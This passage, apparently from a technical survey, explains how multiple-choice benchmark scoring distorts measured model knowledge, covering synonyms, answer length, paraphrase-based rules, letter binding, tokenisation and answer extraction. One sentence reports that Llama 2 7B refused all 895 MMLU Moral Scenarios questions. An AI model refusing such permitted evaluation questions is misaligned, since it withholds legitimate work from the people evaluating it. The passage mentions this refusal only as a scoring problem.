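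| Model | MMLU, hidden | MMLU, lettered | CommonsenseQA, hidden | CommonsenseQA, lettered | Correlation, MMLU | Correlation, CommonsenseQA | Correlation, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 34.7 | 26.8 | 60.0 | 21.8 | −0.84 | −0.91 | −0.42 |
| GPT-3 curie | 34.7 | 26.5 | 58.3 | 21.0 | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 39.7 | 42.8 | 68.9 | 50.8 | 0.45 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
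| davinci-instruct-beta | 39.2 | 41.5 | 69.0 | 53.2 | 0.47 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2 | 55.2 | 71.0 | 86.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.7 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 82.8 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The most extreme case is OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA, where PMA rose from 5.7% with hidden options to 97.7% with letters while accuracy fell from 60% to about chance. The negative correlations are weaker on OpenBookQA, where the raw scores of OPT 30B and curie with hidden options were already close to chance and had little room to fall.

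This is possible because PMA counts the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model that sees only the sentence about kinetics gives 0.03 to "warmth" and 0.01 to "snacks". It is right, but its PMA is only about 0.04. If it then sees lettered options and gives 0.30 to A and 0.25 to D, where D is "warmth", it is wrong, but its PMA is close to 1. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) make the same point about forecasting benchmark scores in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Accuracy depends on whether the right choice gets more probability than a few specific wrong ones, so a forecast must also account for how the probability of those wrong choices changes.

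Small base models often fail at the extra step of matching their chosen answer to its letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated this step in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* by, for example, telling models that corn is yellow and then asking what colour corn is. All the models they tested wrote the colour correctly every time, but some could not reliably pick its letter.

These results don't show that synonyms were harmless when the options were hidden. Putting the options in the prompt removes the competition from synonyms but also changes the task, so the fall in OPT 30B's accuracy shows only that the change of task outweighed any gain from removing the competition. The rise in FLAN-T5's accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because a model that sees the options can compare them. FLAN-T5 had also trained on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so its 21-point gain on MMLU is the cleaner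 result.

The effect of the mutual-information correction also depended on whether the options were hidden or lettered. With two examples, it raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 49.7% to 54.2% when the options were hidden, but lowered it from 66.7% to 53.4% when they had letters. In the hidden format, it lowered accuracy only twice, both times slightly, for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA.

PMA can still be useful. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well results from small models predict which training data will produce the better large model. At small scales, the total probability of all the options, adjusted for length, predicted this at least as well as accuracy did. Near the size of the large model, accuracy tended to be the better predictor.

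### What newer models add

Wiegreffe and colleagues could not be certain that any two of their models differed only in instruction training. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) later compared base and chat versions of eight open models on short texts, such as one about drawing a marble from a bag. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability on the two colours named in the text rose from 0.39 in the base version to 0.99 in the chat version. Most of the other pairs also showed an increase. The chat versions also received instructions, so training may not explain the whole difference, and the texts were not exam questions.

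However, lettered prompts don't guarantee a high PMA in chat models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a model's most probable first token was an option letter. On MMLU, it was a letter on 85.9% of questions for Qwen 2 7B, but only 27.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B, 10.7% for Phi-4 14B and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. When another token is the most probable, that token alone has at least as much probability as the best letter, so the no-flip condition fails. The condition can therefore hold for at most 9.5% of Llama's choices.

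Yet Llama still scored 63.1% when the software compared only the four letters. Much of the missing probability may have gone to openings such as "I believe the answer is", which can lead to any letter and so aren't synonyms for any one option. The condition works well for ruling out an effect of synonyms, but failing to meet it isn't evidence that they lowered accuracy.

*Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) ran a small check of the original examples on GPT-2 and a RedPajama base model with 3 billion parameters, with the options in the prompt. The results were mixed. Both models ranked "U.S. of A." above "Canada", unlike GPT-3 in the work of Holtzman and colleagues. On the bath question, however, GPT-2's top answer was "coffee cup" and RedPajama's was "cup". Both are wrong options from the list, so the models could fail the question even when the prompt contained the exact wording of the right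 answer.

### An estimate of the actual cost

For hidden options, the ceiling is too loose to be useful, and Janeiro and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of synonyms directly. They had Claude write up to five alternative wordings of every option, right and wrong, then added up the probabilities of all the wordings of each option. This sum approximates the ideal prediction, using at most six strings in place of each full set. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their English models, which scored answer texts after five worked examples.

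| Test | Parameters | Listed wording only | Sum over wordings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1 billion | 72.3 | 71.2 | −1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 billion | 46.9 | 48.9 | +2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8 billion | 54.4 | 57.3 | +2.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1 billion | 44.4 | 41.3 | −3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 3 billion | 49.4 | 46.6 | −2.8 |
| HellaSwag | 8 billion | 54.6 | 51.5 | −3.1 |

These results suggest that the benchmark's choice of words lowered the models' scores by 2 to 3 points on ARC-Challenge and raised them by about 3 points on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag result fits the earlier suggestion that many of its wrong endings are oddly written, since rewording them would remove a useful clue. Six wordings can't cover every way of giving an answer, so the full effect of synonyms may be larger.

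Overall accuracy can also change little when many individual answers change. When Janeiro and colleagues scored each option by its single best wording, their billion-parameter English model's results changed on roughly one in ten ARC-Easy questions, with 102 going from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

One of the gains came from a question about identifying a mineral. The right answer, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-probability of −28.9 and ranked last of the four options. Reworded as "Streak test", it rose to −10.6 and ranked first. Rewording had the opposite effect in a genetics question. A wrong option about genes that disappear and reappear in later generations rose from −30.3 to −12.7 when it was reworded as "Genes can skip generations", which placed it above the right answer.

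An estimate of how much accuracy models lose to synonyms will be much too high if it ignores synonyms of the wrong options. Janeiro and colleagues tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on English ARC-Challenge. Rewording only the right answer and keeping its best version raised the models' scores by 6 to 9 points, while doing the same for every option raised them by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

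## Which scoring rules recover the lost knowledge?

Synonyms and answer length both distort answer-text scores, and researchers have tried to correct for them without changing the test. The software still computes the probability of each option's text but uses it differently to score the option. The table compares the main rules. In the formulas, $n$ is the length of option $a$, $w(n)$ is a weight that depends only on length, $d$ is a neutral stub such as "Answer:", and $a^{(0)}, \dots, a^{(k)}$ are the listed wording and $k$ paraphrases of it.

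| Rule | Score | What it corrects | What it assumes | Model runs for four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | $\log P(a \mid q)$ | Nothing | Options are alike in length and wording | 4 |
| Length normalisation | $\log P(a \mid q) / n$ | Penalty on long answers | All tokens are about equally hard to predict | 4 |
| Length prior | $\log P(a \mid q) + \log w(n)$ | Penalty on long answers | One weight suits all answers of the same length | 4 |
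| Mutual information | $\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid d)$ | Unusual wording | Common strings are no likelier to be right | 8 |
| Normalised calibration | $[\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid d)] / n$ | Length and unusual wording | Both of the above | 8 with one stub, 24 with five |
| Best paraphrase | $\max_j \log P(a^{(j)} \mid q)$ | An unlucky choice of words | Paraphrases keep the meaning, and one of them suits the model | 24 with five paraphrases |

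EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that scoring rules that only rescale an existing log-probability need no extra model runs. Running the model again is necessary only when a rule needs the probability of new text.

### How length distorts the score

Dividing by length removes the penalty on long answers but often creates a bias towards them, because the tokens of an answer are not equally hard to predict. The first token is usually the hardest, because each later one has more text before it to narrow the choice. After "the United States of", a model will give "America" a probability close to 1. Easy tokens like this raise a long answer's average, but a one-token answer has only its hard first token.

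The next table uses invented numbers for two questions, with two options each. Every token after the first has a probability of 0.8.

| Question | Option | Tokens | Probability of first token | Log-probability | Per token | With 0.223 added per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Mount Rainier in? | the United States of America (correct) | 5 | 0.05 | −3.89 | −0.78 | −2.77 |
| | Peru | 1 | 0.03 | −3.51 | −3.51 | −3.28 |
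| Which country is Mount Fuji in? | Japan (correct) | 1 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.98 |
| | the United States of America | 5 | 0.05 | −3.89 | −0.78 | −2.77 |

Raw scoring selects Peru as the location of Mount Rainier. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects that error but selects the United States for Mount Fuji, even though "Japan" is about 15 times as probable. The last column gets both questions right because 0.223 is exactly how much each later token lowers the raw score in this example.

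Real models make both kinds of error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B sort texts from Yahoo by topic. With raw probabilities, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. With length normalisation, it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is nearly certain to follow "Business &".

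Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, scored HellaSwag endings by their average log-probability per token. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest of the four and 59% of the time when it was not. Some of that difference may come from the questions themselves. The model's overall accuracy was 62%, which implies that the correct ending is the longest in roughly a quarter of the questions, about what chance would produce. A preference for long endings therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others, and much of the effect cancels out in the overall score.

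Normalisation can also lower scores when the options differ only slightly in length. On Italian tasks of this kind, *Evalita-LLM* (2025) found that dividing each option's log-probability by its length in bytes gave lower accuracy than raw scoring for most models.

### A prior on answer length

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that length normalisation frequently over-corrects, and proposed a replacement called Bayesian accuracy. It computes the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length. The prior is an assumption about length that the evaluator states in advance, and the posterior combines it with the probabilities from the model. A simple posterior of this kind is

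$$P(a \mid q, \text{options}) = \frac{P(a \mid q)\, w(n_a)}{\sum_b P(b \mid q)\, w(n_b)}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. If $w(n) = e^{cn}$, the weight adds $c$ to the log-probability for every token, as in the last column of the table. This cancels a linear length effect, meaning a penalty that grows by the same amount with each token. Division works differently, because it also shrinks the cost of an improbable first token. That is how "the United States of America" beat "Japan".

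Bayesian accuracy needs no extra model runs. Oostermeijer reports that it had consistently lower length bias than both raw and length-normalised scoring, across benchmarks and with different numbers of worked examples. Reducing length bias can lower measured accuracy if the right options on a test tend to be long, because a rule that favours long answers gains points from its bias. A prior on length also can't correct for synonyms, since two wordings of the same length can have very different probabilities.

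Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense correct for both the length and the wording of labels. They normalise each label's probability by its length, then divide by the same quantity measured after neutral inputs, such as an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". With a single neutral input, this amounts to the mutual-information correction divided by length. They tested the method on eight text classification tasks with five worked examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 54.2 with raw probabilities, 54.7 with length normalisation and 63.5 with both corrections. Dividing without first normalising for length reduced it to 15.4, because short labels are probable after any input and the division lowered their scores too much. The combined rule did worse than raw probabilities on two tasks with only four or five simple labels.

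Models that see all the options can also prefer long answers, but for a different reason, which correcting the arithmetic of cloze scoring does not address. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models that process images to choose the description that matched a photograph of a bird. When all four descriptions were short and left out the species name, GPT-4o was right 62.8% of the time. Lengthening only the three wrong descriptions reduced this to 45.2%. The extra detail should have made the wrong descriptions easier to reject, so the model seems to have treated length itself as a sign of correctness.

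### Models that learned the same material in different words

Scoring rules are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows what score those models should get. Janeiro and colleagues therefore trained pairs of models on the same material in English and Spanish, so that a fair rule should give both models in a pair about the same score. The English model learned from a collection of educational web text, and the Spanish model from a translation of it by a language model. They trained pairs at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with a separate tokenizer for each language. Both tokenizers averaged about five characters per token. A tokenizer built for English would have split Spanish answers into more tokens, lowering their total probability.

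Scoring rules that only change the arithmetic did not close the gap. On ARC-Easy, the billion-parameter English model led the Spanish one by 5.3 points with raw scoring, 5.9 after dividing by characters, 8.0 after dividing by tokens and 4.4 with the mutual-information correction. When the models wrote their own answers and only exact matches counted, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

Much of the 5.3-point gap came from the prompt. It placed the Spanish questions between the English words "Question:" and "Answer:". Translating those words reduced the gap to 4.0 points, and adding five worked examples reduced it to 1.8, or 2.3 on average over three training runs. A better treatment of the answers' wording could close only the gap that remained.

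Janeiro and colleagues' rule, ParaEval, scores each option by its most probable wording. They chose the maximum to test whether a model knows a fact in at least one form rather than every form. The table shows percentage accuracy with the listed wordings, followed by the English lead in points under each rule.

| Test | Parameters | English | Spanish | Lead, listed wording | Lead, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
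| HellaSwag | 1 billion | 44.4 | 43.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 3 billion | 49.4 | 48.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 8 billion | 54.6 | 53.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 1 billion | 72.3 | 70.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 3 billion | 79.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 8 billion | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1 billion | 38.6 | 37.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 billion | 46.9 | 45.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
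| ARC-Challenge | 8 billion | 54.4 | 53.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 33.5 | 30.9 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3 billion | 37.3 | 33.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 8 billion | 41.2 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Over the twelve comparisons, the average gap fell by about four fifths, from 1.7 points to 0.3. The MMLU results are the most convincing because the gap at one billion parameters is many times larger than the variation between training runs. On ARC-Challenge, the gap at that size is no larger than the variation. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter results come from single runs.

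ParaEval works less well with length normalisation. On ARC-Easy at 1 billion parameters, dividing by the number of characters gave a gap of 4.3 points with the listed wordings and 2.5 with paraphrases. Some of ParaEval's success in the table therefore depends on using raw probabilities.

The paired models may also not know the same things, since equal training material doesn't guarantee equal knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions, the English models stayed 2.2 to 6.6 points ahead even after Janeiro and colleagues accepted more wordings of each right answer. The gap fell below 2 points only when language models judged the answers instead.

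### Back-translation and larger models

English and Spanish differ in more than wording, so Janeiro and colleagues also made a comparison within English. They translated the training text into Spanish and back, then trained a billion-parameter model on the result. On ARC-Easy, it scored 70.0% against 72.3% for the model trained on the original text, and ParaEval reduced this 2.3-point gap to 0.1 points. On HellaSwag, ParaEval overshot, turning the original model's 4.4-point lead into a 1.3-point deficit.

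One question about preventing disease shows how training text affects the score. The right answer, "getting a vaccination", had a log-probability of −7.6 in the original model and −16.2 in the back-translated one, and both models picked wrong options. When the answer was shortened to "vaccination", the log-probabilities rose to −4.5 and −1.6, and both models answered correctly.

Janeiro and colleagues then tested four existing open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Nemotron-3 120B and GPT-OSS 120B. ParaEval reduced the English lead on ARC-Challenge from 7.3 points to 6.3 for Llama, from 4.4 to 3.1 for Qwen, from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron and from 12.2 to 9.9 for GPT-OSS. Across all the tests and models, it removed about a quarter of the gap on average. These models presumably saw much more English than Spanish in training, so much of the remaining gap may be a real difference in knowledge.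 Nobody knows how large the gap should be, so these results are much weaker evidence for the rule than those from the paired models.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

The main paraphrases came from Claude Opus 4.6. It first answered each question in its own words, and Janeiro and colleagues added that answer to the right option's paraphrases if it was correct. Claude then wrote alternatives for all four options together, with instructions to include very short, medium and longer versions. Software deleted duplicates and any paraphrase that matched a wording of another option. The procedure slightly favours the right option, because only that option can gain a wording written as a natural answer to the question.

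The human check covered only 20 paraphrases in each language. Two annotators accepted 19 of the English ones and all of the Spanish ones. The rejected paraphrase gave a description, but its question asked for two terms. With so few paraphrases checked, the true English error rate could easily be several times the observed 5%.

The choice of paraphraser also matters. The English model with 8 billion parameters scored 54.6% on HellaSwag with the listed endings. Under ParaEval, it scored 51.6% with Claude's paraphrases, 53.8% with GPT-5's and 54.9% with Gemini's. Janeiro and colleagues say that all three paraphrasers reduce the gaps. This is clearly true on ARC and MMLU, but on HellaSwag, Gemini's paraphrases left English leads of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 points at the three sizes, compared with 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6 originally, so the large reductions there depend on Claude's wording.

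Once the paraphrases exist, using them adds fairly little time. Evaluating the 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors took 55 seconds with paraphrases and 23 seconds without them.

### The best wording or the sum of all wordings

The ideal rule adds the probabilities of all the strings that express an option. ParaEval uses only the highest probability among about six wordings. If the highest of six probabilities is $m$, their sum lies between $m$ and $6m$. The sum is close to $m$ when one wording is much more probable than the others, so the two rules usually agree in that case.

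Janeiro and colleagues compared the maximum, the sum and the average log-probability of the wordings. For the ARC-Challenge models with 3 billion parameters, the English lead was 0.5 points with the maximum, 1.4 with the sum and 6.0 with the average. The average leaves the largest gap because one awkward paraphrase can lower the score of an option even if the model gives high probability to its other wordings. The sum is closer to the ideal in theory, but it left a larger gap than the maximum. This favours the maximum only if the paired models have equal knowledge.

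Adding the probabilities of different wordings can also count some probability twice when one wording is the start of another, as with "vaccination" and "vaccination against measles". *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) avoids this for numbers such as 2 and 20 by requiring a line break at the end of each answer. Each score is then the probability of one complete answer, so nothing is counted twice. This adds one token per option and requires no extra runs.

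Using more paraphrases generally narrowed the gap between the paired models. When Janeiro and colleagues pooled wordings from Claude, GPT and Gemini, the gap on ARC-Easy at 1 billion parameters fell from 2.3 points with one wording to 0.5 points with thirteen.

### Do wrong options gain as much as right ones?

Paraphrasing raises the best log-probability of wrong options about as much as that of right ones. Across the six combinations of language and model size that Janeiro and colleagues examined, the average gains usually differed by less than 0.3. Accuracy fell for the billion-parameter English model on ARC-Easy, where wrong options gained 1.79 and right ones 1.50. It rose for Spanish on ARC-Challenge, where right options gained 1.83 and wrong ones 1.71. Accuracy could change even if the average gains were equal, because a large gain for any one of three wrong options is enough to overturn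 a correct choice.

Rewording only the right answers inflated scores especially on MMLU, where it raised the billion-parameter English model's score from 33.3% to 62.5%. Rewording every option raised the score only to 34.0%.

Some of the gains also come from shorter wording. In a question about motion, the wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" had a log-probability of −20.8. Shortening it to "distance traveled" raised that to −4.4, above the right answer, "the direction of the motion", at −7.2. Janeiro and colleagues argue that brevity is not the main cause, since ParaEval chose the shortest option on 33.8% of the English questions, the same share as ordinary scoring. But that figure doesn't show how often the winning paraphrase was shorter than the wording it replaced.

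### Ignorance or unfamiliar wording

Every rule in this family uses the probabilities of strings that the model didn't write. If all the tested wordings of the right option get low probabilities, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but express it in a wording that nobody tried. Both cases produce the same low probabilities, so none of these rules can distinguish them. Adding paraphrases makes the problem rarer but can't show that every wording has been covered.

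Rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1 can hide how little probability the model gave them. In an example from *JET* (2026), two candidate answers with probabilities of 6% and 2% become 75% and 25%. The result looks like a fairly confident choice, although 92% of the model's probability was on other strings, some of which may have been the right answer in different words.

Rescoring can miss knowledge that models show in their written answers. When Janeiro and colleagues gave their small models no worked examples, answer-text scoring marked the models wrong on several questions they had answered correctly in writing.

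## What goes wrong when the model answers with a letter?

Scoring letters nearly eliminates competition between synonyms for probability, because each option has one short label. But the model also has to match its answer to the right letter, a skill Robinson, Rytting and Wingate named symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*.

### Matching an answer to its letter

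One of their examples is a question whose three options are foods. With the order "pizza", "lollipop", "French beans", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, which stood for pizza. When they reversed the order, it still gave the highest probability to A, which now stood for French beans.

One study measured binding, a model's ability to match each answer to its letter, by giving the model each question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and calculating how often it chose its most frequent answer. A model that always chooses the same answer scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. A model that always outputs A scores 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Instruct and Codex, versions of GPT-3 trained further on instructions and on computer code, scored about twice as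 high as GPT-3.

The next table shows percentage accuracy with five worked examples. The cloze figure is the highest score from three scoring rules: raw, length-normalised and corrected for the answer's general probability. In StoryCloze, the model picks the right ending to a story, and RACE-m contains reading questions from middle-school exams.

| Test | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letter | Instruct, cloze | Instruct, letter | Codex, cloze | Codex, letter |
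|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 and Instruct score one point apart with cloze scoring and 36 points apart when they answer with a letter. The cloze scores suggest that the two models have about the same knowledge of science, so most of the 36 points must come from how well they use the lettered format. That includes both binding (matching each letter to its option) and comparing the options, and we can't separate the two from the table.

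Some evidence from inside newer models suggests that they bind the chosen option to its letter in a separate step. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the numbers a model computes at a given token. Right after the last option, a probe could already identify the winning option. Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters but left the option texts in place. The same probe still identified the position of the winning text, but it could no longer predict the letter. Just before the answer, in the model's last stages of computation, probing could predict the letter but not the position.

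The models therefore seem to select an option first and then find its letter. If the second step fails, they can give the wrong letter even after selecting the right option. However, the questions were easy, and the study does not measure how often this step fails on a real benchmark.

Training on multiple-choice questions may not fix a model's weak binding of letters to options. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models still preferred certain letters after such training, which they attributed mainly to poor binding. Binding errors are sometimes visible in written replies, when a model gives the letter of one option and the text of another. Molfese and colleagues found only 2 such cases in 1,000 manually checked replies from instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. That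 count misses binding errors in replies that gave only a letter.

### "A" with and without a space

Most tokenizers treat "A" and " A", with a leading space, as different tokens, and a model gives each its own probability. Suppose a model assigns 0.25 to "A", 0.20 to " A", 0.30 to "B" and 0.02 to " B". Software that compares only the letters without a space picks B, by 0.30 to 0.25. Adding the two variants of each letter gives A 0.45 and B 0.32, so the answer becomes A.

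This is surface form competition again, on a small scale. It is much easier to fix than competition between synonyms because a letter has only a few variants, including the letter in brackets or in bold type, and software can add up their probabilities.

Evaluators usually read only one variant, and the end of the prompt determines which. If the prompt stops at "Answer:", the software looks for " D" (token 423 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary). If the prompt also includes the space after the colon, the software looks for "D" (token 35). The bare letter has the advantage of matching the token in the list of options, while the tokenizer by default produces the letter with its space from the text "Answer: D".

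Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two conventions in *Mind the Gap*. On MMLU without worked examples, all 15 of their models scored higher when the space and the letter formed one token. The gain was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.1 for Mistral 7B. The largest gap on any of their six benchmarks was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B, so large models can be affected too.

The convention also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space was separate from the letter, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% when the two were joined. Both leads are small, so the change in ranking is not surprising. The more serious problem is that published scores often omit where the space went, and widely used evaluation programs place it differently.

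Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend making the space part of the letter's token and comparing models only under that convention. In their experiment, the prompt's ending changed along with the token, so the result doesn't show how much the split between "A" and " A" lowers accuracy within a single prompt. A prompt that ends in a space may be strange text for the model to continue, which could lower accuracy even without any split.

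### When the first token isn't the answer

Letter scoring uses only the start of the reply, where a chat model may write "Sure!" or refuse to answer. Cappelletti and colleagues also describe how a reply can begin "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid option letter but is only used as an article.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the top-ranked letter with the option the model then chose in its text. For some instruction-tuned models, the two differed more than 60% of the time. Models trained heavily on conversation or safety were especially affected, and telling them to begin with an option letter did not solve the problem.

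These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and even among them the rate varied widely. In *Look at the Text*, a follow-up on MMLU, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked four chat models to reply with a single letter. They also shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if a model always gives the same answer and 2 bits if its answers are spread evenly over four options.

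| Model | Mismatch (%) | Accuracy, first token (%) | Accuracy, written (%) | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Judged by its first token alone, Gemma would seem barely better than guessing, but its written answers were right half the time. When the first token rarely disagreed with the written answer, as with Mistral, the choice of method made almost no difference. When the two disagreed more than 50% of the time, written answers varied less with the order of the options than first-token answers did, even after a statistical correction for letter preference.

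Part of the problem is that the software reads the letter at the wrong position. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made the letter its third token, and the Llama 2 models always began with a space. Reading the letter at the later position made the results slightly more stable, but they were still less stable than the written answers.

Refusals are harder to score. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject. First-token scoring still records a choice for each one, so it produces an accuracy for questions the model would not answer. Scoring the written answers gives 0%, which reflects the refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

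One remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. Cappelletti and colleagues began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the letter that came next. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, an option letter was the most probable next token on under 10% of questions without the prefill and on 99.3% with it. Letter accuracy rose by 5.3 points.

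Prefilling raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 33.9% to 72.1% on the same test, and asking the model to answer only with one of the options raised it to 70.2%. But that request lowered Mistral Nemo 12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%, while prefilling raised it to 66.0%. Prefilling was more dependable, although it lowered Gemma 7B's score from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral choices.

### Finding the answer in the text

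Scoring the written reply avoids the first-token problem, but software must then find the answer in the text. Molfese and colleagues checked how well several methods do this. Four people read 1,000 replies to MMLU questions from eight models and noted which option, if any, each reply chose. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the human readers, measured as Cohen's kappa times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. xFinder, the language model trained to extract answers, comes in two sizes.

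| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed answer form | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token letter | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt asked for an answer in the form "Answer: C" with no reasoning, every text-based method was nearly as accurate as a person. When the model reasoned first, accuracy fell to 84.3 for the patterns and about 90 for the trained readers, while agreement between people was still 97.0.

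Patterns for extracting the answer letter mostly fail by finding nothing or by finding the wrong letter. When earlier patterns find no match, a common rule for MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. A reply that ends "but I am not sure" is then scored as choosing option I. How often this fallback is used depends on the model. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the first and most reliable pattern matched over 95% of replies from most models, but only about 70 to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting such as missing spaces.

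With reasoning models, the rule used to extract the answer from a reply can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied several such rules to the Qwen3 models' replies on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the resulting percentage accuracy.

| Rule | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase such as "The answer is" | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
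| Option letter in brackets | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| Longer list of answer phrases | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| The LM Evaluation Harness's rule for this test | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Asking again with "Answer:" | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

The first four rules come from work on the original MMLU, so some of the low scores are due to the rules fitting MMLU-Pro poorly. But even with the rule made for MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 32B scored about 5 points lower than with the method in the last row, which gives the model its own reasoning, adds "Answer:" and reads off a letter.

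Two further results suggest that the second request raises the score by recovering the model's original answer more accurately, rather than by letting the model answer afresh. When people judged 300 cases where the methods disagreed, they sided with the second request far more often than with the patterns. Jo and colleagues also had other models extract the final answer. On MMLU, Qwen3 32B scored 87.1% when it extracted the answers from its own reasoning, and 86.9% when Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, extracted them. A model that small is unlikely to know most of the answers itself, so they must have been in the reasoning already.

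Extraction errors affect some models more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and their choice. On multiple-choice tests, pattern matching understated Qwen3 32B's score by 23.8 points and lowered its rank by about 18 places, but changed the scores of the four Gemma 3 models by no more than 0.3 points. The software nearly always found Qwen's final answer, but failures to match it with the key accounted for 23.3 of the 23.8 points. Extra words, such as the option's text after its letter, are a likely cause.

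### A second model as reader

Many evaluators now use another language model to identify the letter chosen in a reply. The evaluation in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first checks the reply against five patterns, then has GPT-4o mini identify the letter. It uses the pattern-matching result only when GPT-4o mini doesn't return a letter.

A model that reads the reply can also be given the answer key and judge whether the two agree. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared such judges with labels from a larger model, which matched human raters 97.5% of the time. On MMLU replies, pattern matching agreed with those labels 88.1% of the time, Qwen3 14B 98.6%, and Qwen3 0.6B only 50.2%, about the same as a coin toss. A small model can still judge well if it is trained for the task. One a third the size of Qwen3 0.6B reached 98.5%.

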